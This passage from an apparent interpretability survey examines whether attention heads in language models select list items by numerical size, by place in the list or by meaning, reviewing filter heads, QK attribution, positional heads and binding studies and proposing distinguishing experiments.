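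There are good reasons to doubt *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*. Its abstract says that eight even-numbered heads are enough for a perfect repair, but another passage says that the repair needs all 32 heads and that no smaller set helps at all. The architecture also gives even-numbered heads no special role, because swapping two heads that share keys and values, along with their weights, doesn't change the model's output. Finally, the error depends on the prompt's format, so the repair could work by removing the format's influence on a comparison made elsewhere in the model.

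### Filter heads

Among heads that select items from a list in a large pretrained model, the most thoroughly tested ones select by meaning. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B a list of items followed by a request, such as finding the fruit. Certain heads in the middle layers attend from the end of the prompt to the fruit.

They tested the two sides of the QK circuit separately. First, they took the query vectors from a prompt that asked for a fruit and put them into a prompt that asked for a vehicle from a different list. The heads' attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit in the new list. With 79 heads patched together, the model named the fruit in 86% of cases, compared with 0% for 79 random heads. When they also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the model named the unrelated item in 78% of cases.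 The queries therefore encode the condition, and the keys encode the properties of each item.

The heads were also necessary. When Sen Sharma and colleagues forced them to attend only to the start token, accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly fell to 22.5%, whereas doing the same to random heads left it at 99.6%. On counting questions, however, accuracy fell only to 90%, so the model has other ways to process a list.

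Both QK tests would work for a claim that a head orders numbers. Suppose a prompt contains 3 and 12 and asks the model to name the largest. Replacing the head's query with its query from a "name the smallest" prompt should make it attend to the 3 instead of the 12. Keeping the original query but swapping the keys of the 3 and the 12 should also make it attend to the 3.

Sen Sharma and colleagues compared conditions based on type of object, profession, nationality, the country of a landmark and rhyme. The success rate for rhyme was only 4%, which they take as a sign that these heads handle meaning but not sound or spelling. Nobody knows yet whether these heads also handle number size.

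Finding the largest number also differs logically from finding a fruit, because whether 9 is the largest depends on the other numbers in the list. Softmax could handle this dependence for the maximum, as it does in a largest-number head, but a head that finds the next larger number also needs a query that depends on the current number.

When the question came before the list, the mechanism changed, and transferring the queries had almost no effect. The model apparently checks each item as it processes it and stores a mark on those that fit, which later heads detect. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced one item's activations with those from a prompt in which it was the right answer, and made sure that no other item carried a mark. The model then tended to choose the marked item, even though neither of the questions involved asked for it.

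A similar mark is a serious alternative explanation for any head that seems to pick out the largest number. Under a causal mask, the mark could only mean "largest so far", which is what Hindupur and colleagues found at the second of three numbers. An investigator could test for this by planting such a mark on a smaller number. The head's attention would move to that number if it reads marks, but stay on the largest if it reads size.

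Some methods use attention heads to re-rank search results, but the resulting scores measure relevance and are not evidence that a head orders numbers by size. These methods give a language model a search query and several documents, and score each document by the attention that its tokens receive from the query's tokens. In *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking*, Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026) found that the most useful heads vary with the dataset, and they trained a small network to choose heads for each query.

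### The test that is still missing

Each of these cases has passed some of the tests in earlier sections, but none has passed the combination that an ordering claim needs.

| Heads | Does attention follow number size? | Main causal evidence | Function it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than heads, GPT-2 small | No, they attend to the start year at any size | Place in a circuit whose MLPs compare | Carrying a number |
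| Successor head, Pythia-1.4B | The OV test does not cover attention | Ablation on ordinary text | Producing the next token in a fixed order |
| Head 14 in layer 14, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No, it attends to the first number at any size | Patching changes which position wins | Carrying a number |
| Strongest heads in other Qwen models | Unknown | Patching and steering | Writing a comparison or an answer |
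| Filter heads, Llama-70B | Unknown | Moving queries, swapping keys, ablation | Selecting items by meaning |

A suitable experiment would give a language model an unsorted list and the start of the sorted version, such as "12, 3, 7, 20. Sorted: 3, 7,". A next-larger head should attend to the 12, or to the 7 if the sorted part ends at 3. If 9 replaces the 12 in the original prompt, the head should attend to the 9, while a successor head would still favour "8". Patching the next-larger head's attention weights and value vectors separately would then show whether the model uses the head's selection.

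### Numbers in several tokens and heads in deep layers

Even a well-designed experiment is harder to interpret in a pretrained model, partly because a number can take up several tokens. The greater-than task avoids some of this difficulty by using years whose last two digits form a separate token. The questions that Bhardia and colleagues asked don't avoid it, because a four-digit number takes up four positions in the Qwen models and Gemma but only two in Llama. "Attention to the number" therefore covers different things in different models.

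A mechanism that compares only some of the digits can also appear to compare whole numbers. Patching the first digits of the two numbers had a measurable effect in all the Qwen models, which is consistent with the importance of first digits for size. Two random four-digit numbers have different first digits in eight out of nine cases, so a mechanism that compared only the first digits and guessed on ties would be right about 94% of the time.

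Inspecting a head's weights is also less informative, because a head in a deep layer no longer receives plain embeddings. Gould and colleagues partly addressed this by passing each token through the first MLP before applying the OV matrix. For their head in layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, this method still leaves out everything layers 1 to 11 add, including any comparison they make.

A model's representation of numerical order may also stop depending on particular heads. In patching and ablation experiments on number sequences, Roy Choudhury found that certain heads build this representation in early layers. The residual stream then carries it in a distributed form, and ablating single heads has little effect on it in later layers. The abstract includes no model names or figures, so this is better treated as a possibility to check than as an established pattern. If it holds, ablating late heads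 one by one would miss the heads that created the representation.

### Attention superposition

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a model spreads one attention function over several heads, while each head takes part in several functions. This could hide an ordering function, as an invented example shows. On the list 3, 7, 12, head A gives the numbers attention weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and head B gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Head A raises the logits of the numbers it attends to, and head B lowers the logits of the numbers it attends to by the same amount. Together they raise the logit of "12", lower that of "3" and leave that of "7" unchanged, so the pair favours the largest number although neither head attends only to that number.

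In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for such functions in an 18-layer language model at Anthropic. They trained a set of 100,000 features to replace an attention layer. Each feature moves one kind of information, using its own weighted combination of the layer's attention patterns. The weights can be negative, as in the example.

When each feature was restricted to a single head, it took two to four times as many active features to reproduce the layer's output equally well, and the features were harder to interpret. Functions also seemed to cross layers, since one shared set of features for the heads of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate sets.

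These results, which Jermyn and colleagues present as preliminary, are averages over everything an attention layer does. Some functions remained fairly concentrated. For example, features that continue a repeated passage by copying what followed last time relied mainly on heads already known for this. An ordering function could still sit in one or two heads, but testing heads one at a time can't show that no such function exists. A practical alternative is to learn a mask over all heads and patch the selected ones at the same time, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did.

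These features reuse the model's own attention patterns, so they don't explain why a head attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues call this the core remaining problem.

### Attributing attention scores to features

QK attribution, which Kamath and colleagues developed at Anthropic, addresses that problem directly. It uses sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at the query position as a sum of features $f_a$ and at the attended position as a sum of features $g_b$, each with a remainder. Before scaling, the attention score then becomes

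$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j = \sum_{a,b} f_a^\top W_{QK}\, g_b + \text{terms with constants and remainders}.$$

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features to the score. For a head in a deep layer, these terms replace the table over tokens that was available in toy models.

Splitting an attention score into contributions from individual features could show whether a claimed ordering head responds to number size or to an answer chosen earlier in the model. Suppose the head gives the 12 in the list 3, 7, 12 a score of 6. If 5 of that comes from a feature for "large number", the head probably responds to size. If 5 comes from a feature for "correct answer", an earlier component has already chosen the 12.

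Kamath and colleagues found the second kind of head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The heads that fetch the answer respond to a "correct answer" feature on the option 1945. Part of this response comes from a constant on the query side, so the heads favour correct answers whatever the query is. A plot of their attention would make it look as if the heads themselves identify the date.

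They also found heads whose attention depends on a relation between two numbers. The model answers "yes" when asked whether 18+5=23 and "no" when asked whether 18+6=23. With the correct equation, one group of heads attends more strongly from the 23 to the 5. A feature for numbers that are 5 apart is active at the 23 and interacts with the feature for "5". With the incorrect equation, the corresponding interaction with "6" lowers these heads' scores, and a second group of heads responds instead.

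This is perhaps the closest thing in a pretrained model to a QK circuit that compares two numbers, but it checks whether a number is consistent with a sum, not which number is larger. The evidence for the sum is limited to attention patterns and attributions. The causal evidence comes from a different question handled by the same heads, whether a banana is yellow. Replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" on the query side shifted the heads' attention and flipped the answer to that question.

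More attention to one position means less for the others, so the investigator also has to compare the terms for the 12 with those for the 7. The method does not automatically identify which differences are important.

Self-repair also complicates interventions based on these attributions. To change how the model completed a repeated name, Kamath and colleagues had to alter the scores of roughly 3–10% of all heads, apparently because later heads began to attend to the name when earlier ones stopped. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

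## Testing heads that pick items by their place in a list

When lists are sorted, a head that picks items by place can look like one that picks them by size. For example, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. On the list 12, 7, 3, with one token per number and no commas, it attends from the 3 to the 7 and from the 7 to the 12, as a next-larger head would. The list 7, 12, 3 distinguishes them, because from the 3 the previous-token head attends to the 12 and the next-larger head attends to the 7.

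A few unsorted lists in the test set aren't enough to distinguish a head that picks items by position from one that ranks their values. Suppose each list has four numbers, with 80% of the lists sorted from largest to smallest and the rest in random order. A head that always attends to the third item will attend to the third largest number in 85% of the lists.

### Heads that attend a fixed distance back

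Clark and colleagues found in 2019 that some BERT heads attend mostly to the current token, the previous one or the next one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls these positional heads. It describes previous-token heads as an essential part of induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by copying what followed last time.

*exBERT* (2019), a tool for exploring attention, checked one BERT head that seemed to attend to the next word, and it did so in 50 of 50 cases. The head's true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. Haklay and colleagues rechecked the "previous-token" head in Pythia-160M, and it did far worse.

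*Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (2024) shows how to build a head that attends exactly $h$ tokens back. The query at position $t$ encodes the position $t-h$, and each key encodes only its own position, so the score does not depend on which token is there. This suggests a two-part test. Changing the token at distance $h$ should leave attention where it is, and inserting a token just before the query should move attention to whichever token is now $h$ places back.

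In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) measure how much a head's attention depends on position and how much on the tokens themselves. A head acts positionally on an input if its attention scores stay at the same positions when the earlier tokens are reordered, and symbolically if each score moves with its token. The researchers swap two blocks of text and compare the average attention weights on the two blocks before and after. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.1 both times, their cosine similarity is 1, which is the positional score for that swap. The symbolic score compares the new weights with the old ones in reverse order, which gives 0.32 here. A head that attends evenly scores 1 on both, and the researchers prove that only even attention can be purely positional and purely symbolic at once.

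A high symbolic score means a head isn't picking items by their place in the list, but it doesn't show that the head orders them by size, because a head that always attends to the token "9" would also score high.

The scores also depend on which place in the list the question asks about. On a prompt listing 256 people and their favourite colours, early heads in Gemma-2-2b tended to be positional and late heads symbolic. Symbolic behaviour was most common when the question concerned the start of the list, and the balance between the two shifted as the question moved towards the end. An investigator should therefore ask about several places before labelling a head.

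### When a number sets the distance

A head can respond to a number and still choose which tokens to attend to by their position. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained a 12-layer transformer with one head per layer on a task in which each number gives a distance, so from a 2 the model has to go back two places. Changing the query number moves the attention, as it would in a next-larger head, but the sizes of the attended tokens don't affect where it goes.

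They also show why such heads have trouble with long inputs. Rotary position encoding turns queries and keys by an angle $\theta$ per position. If all keys point the same way before this rotation, a query for distance $h$ can give a token at distance $m$ the score

$$s(m) = \cos\big((m-h)\,\theta\big),$$

up to a constant factor. The score peaks at $m = h$, but it peaks again after a full turn, so $\theta$ must be no more than about $2\pi/n$ to single out one of $n$ positions. The right position then leads its neighbour by at most about $2\pi^2/n^2$, which is 0.077 for 16 positions and 0.002 for 100.

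A letter version of the task requires matching symbols instead of counting places. The model trained on it stayed above 90% accuracy on sequences of up to 850 tokens, 53 times the training length, whereas the model trained on distances hardly generalised. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, tested without reasoning on one-step versions of length 100, all scored below 10% on the distance task and above 65% on the letter task. These results measure only accuracy, so they fit the explanation but don't show which heads are responsible.

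### Heads that find the right letter in Chinchilla

"The third item" can also mean the third in a list, however many tokens each item takes up. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied heads that pick items this way in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads. The model had to answer multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D. It was right 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version was right 26% of the time, barely better than guessing. The smaller version did somewhat better (32%) when scored on the text of the answers, so turning an answer into its letter seems to be a separate skill.

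Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each component directly raised the correct letter's logit relative to the other three. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Copying their outputs from a question with a different answer recovered most of the model's performance on that other question.

The heads fell into four rough groups. "Correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer. A second group attends about equally to all four labels, a third mostly to one fixed label, and a fourth to the last few tokens. A head that always attends to C will attend to the correct label on about a quarter of questions, so an investigator has to vary which letter is correct to tell it from a correct-letter head.

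Each label comes before its answer text, and the causal mask stops information from flowing back to it, so the label normally can't contain the information that its answer is right. It seems more likely that other components determine the right answer and the correct-letter heads then find its label. One head in layer 24 attends to the text of the right answer and supplies information to the correct-letter heads' queries.

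Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the query matches the label's key because both encode "nth item in a list". For the third label, for example, both would contain "third". They collected queries and keys from 1,024 questions, subtracted the averages and applied singular value decomposition. Three dimensions captured 65–80% of the variance, and attention computed from those three alone worked as well as the original.

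In these three dimensions, the keys for the four labels form the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries for each answer point towards the matching corner, though they are more scattered than the keys. This is evidence that the queries match the labels, but not that the heads represent the labels' order. Four distinct categories need three dimensions once the average is subtracted, and the corners of a tetrahedron have no inherent order. The same geometry would appear if the heads encoded the letters themselves rather than their places in the list.

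### What the new labels exposed

On ordinary multiple-choice questions, C is always the third label, so we can't tell whether a head uses a label's place or its letter. Lieberum and colleagues changed the prompts to separate the two, but kept the three dimensions they had found using the labels A, B, C and D.

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Other separators, or no introductory sentence | Little difference |
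| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | The three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 as labels | The model did poorly even without an intervention, and the heads did not seem to contribute |

The heads seem to encode both an item's place and the four familiar letters. If they encoded only place, random letters would have done no harm, and if they encoded only the familiar letters, there would have been nothing to recover. With random letters, the queries and keys still pointed in roughly the usual directions but were closer to the average, so they matched less strongly.

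The result for number labels is weak evidence for or against the nth-item hypothesis, because the model could barely do the task. Absolute token position is a less likely explanation, because the patched questions had different lengths and a query for "position 110" would have missed the right label.

Lists labelled X, P, B, G are also rare in ordinary text, and a general nth-item feature might be weaker on them, as Lieberum and colleagues note. Putting the familiar letters in a new order, such as D, B, A, C, could test this. If the third answer is correct, a head that matches places should attend to the A. A head that treats the third answer as "C" should attend to the fourth label, and the model's mistake would then show that the head encodes the letter rather than the place.

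### A direction that encodes order

Other researchers have looked for order in a model's activations instead of in particular heads. Feng and Steinhardt (*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, 2023) proposed that models tag things that belong together with matching vectors, called binding IDs. The model had trouble telling nearby vectors apart, but not distant ones.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that these tags largely reflect order. Their prompts put seven objects in seven boxes. One prompt began "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", listed five more objects and their boxes, and ended with "Box Z contains the". In layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, one principal component of the activation at the box's letter rose with the box's place in the list.

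They then moved the activation for Box Z along that component in equal steps.

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object at that place | coffee | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The one miss fits their account, in which each place in the list occupies a range along the component, so steps of equal size can stay within a range or skip over one.

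Two controls separate order from token position. Adding filler words at the front shifts every token without changing the order, and the component had almost no correlation with the filler's length. The component also still followed order across prompts in which boxes had the same token position but different places in the order. It also tracked order in texts that mentioned objects and boxes without saying which object was in which box, so it encodes order more than the link between an object and its box.

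### What the model counts

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, tested whether the order is one of names or of facts. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. When the question was about Carol, or a name in the equivalent place, the model's state was closer to the average for the second fact than to the average for the third name in at least 96% of cases in each of three models.

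Zhou also averaged the change in the model's state when the question moved from one fact to another, and added this "ordinal vector" to questions about new lists of four facts. The model then gave the content of the intended fact in 84.1% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% in Gemma-3-4B and 36.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length did so in at most 0.01% of cases. When facts had two subjects, a vector chosen by the order of facts worked in 65.3% of Qwen cases, and one chosen by the order of names never did. An investigator using a list such as "12 and 3, then 7" therefore has to consider that the model may treat the 7 as the second item rather than the third.

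A model can track order along more than one dimension. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts that give several facts about each person, such as birthplace and current home. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the activations formed a grid, with people along one direction and types of fact along the other, both in the order the text introduced them. Shuffling the facts about later people largely preserved the grid. But facts with similar meanings also had similar coordinates, so the fact-type direction doesn't encode order alone.

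None of these studies establishes which heads read the order. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) comes closer, reporting single heads that help models judge the order in which passages appeared. Removing one head lowered accuracy from 0.60 to 0.50 in Mistral-7B and from 0.65 to 0.60 in Qwen2.5-7B. These effects are small, and both models did poorly on the task even with the head intact.

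### When place is only approximate

A model that uses order may not use it precisely. In experiments by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, position became unreliable in the middle of long lists, and retrieval by name (lexical) or by direct pointer (reflexive) compensated. Many of the answers that none of these three mechanisms explained came from places close to the one the position signal indicated.

They captured this in a formula for the logit of item $i$:

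$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R].$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the items that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate. The first term is a bell curve centered on $i_P$, with a width $\sigma$ that depends on the place in the list. The other two terms each raise only one item. Fitted to Gemma-2-2b, the formula predicted the model's output probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical. Using only the positional term, as a sharp peak, scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 from giving every item the same probability. Keeping all three terms but making the positional one a sharp peak scored about 0.85.

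A head that reads such a blurred signal might attend to the ninth or eleventh item when the tenth is correct, so its hit rate would be poor even though it follows place in the list. It helps to record how far each miss is from the predicted item. Misses next to that item suggest that the head tracks order imprecisely, while misses spread over the whole list suggest a different mechanism.

How much a model relies on position also depends on its design. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran the same kind of patching test on 22 models. Position was the most common of the three mechanisms in the 13 models that apply rotary encoding throughout, but in none of the nine that vary the encoding between layers. Its share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in Gemma-4 2B.

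Those models differ in many ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models trained the same way. Removing the position encoding from layers that attend to the whole text cut the ratio of positional to other retrieval from 0.30 to 0.14. Restricting half the layers to nearby tokens while keeping the encoding did not lower the ratio. Training data can also matter. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text retrieved items mainly by position, and adding images to the training data shifted them towards matching content.

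### Third item or third largest?

Suppose a head attends from the end of the prompt to the 7 in the list 20, 12, 7, 3. The head may be picking the third item, the second item from the end, the third largest number, or the token "7" itself. Reordering the list distinguishes place from size, a longer list distinguishes the third item from the second-to-last, and new numbers test whether the head depends on the token "7".

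| List | Third item | Second from the end | Third largest | Token "7" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted: 20, 12, 7, 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Reversed: 3, 7, 12, 20 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Shuffled: 7, 20, 3, 12 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| New numbers: 15, 4, 18, 9, 6, 11 | 18 | 6 | 11 | none |

Reversing a list of five would not have separated place from rank here, because the third item stays in the middle and is still the third largest. We would also need to add filler words before the list to rule out that the head picks a fixed token position.

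In a GPT-style model, the two main explanations, that the head picks the third item or that it picks the third-largest number, require different computations. At an item's own position, the model can compute the item's place in the list, because that depends only on what came before, but it can't always compute the item's final rank by size. In the shuffled list, the 7 comes first, and its rank depends on three later numbers that the causal mask prevents its position from attending to. The key at the 7 therefore can't contain its final rank, and a head that picks the third-largest number would need a query that already reflects the whole list.

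An intervention can test the same distinction. The investigator averages the change in the model's state when a question about another list asks for the fourth item instead of the third, as Zhou did with facts, and adds this vector before the head runs on the shuffled list. If the head follows place, its attention should move from the 3 to the 12. If it follows rank and the vector shifts rank instead of place, its attention should move from the 7 to the 3, the fourth largest number. If its attention doesn't move, the investigator should first check that the model's answer changed, because the vector may not have worked on lists of numbers.
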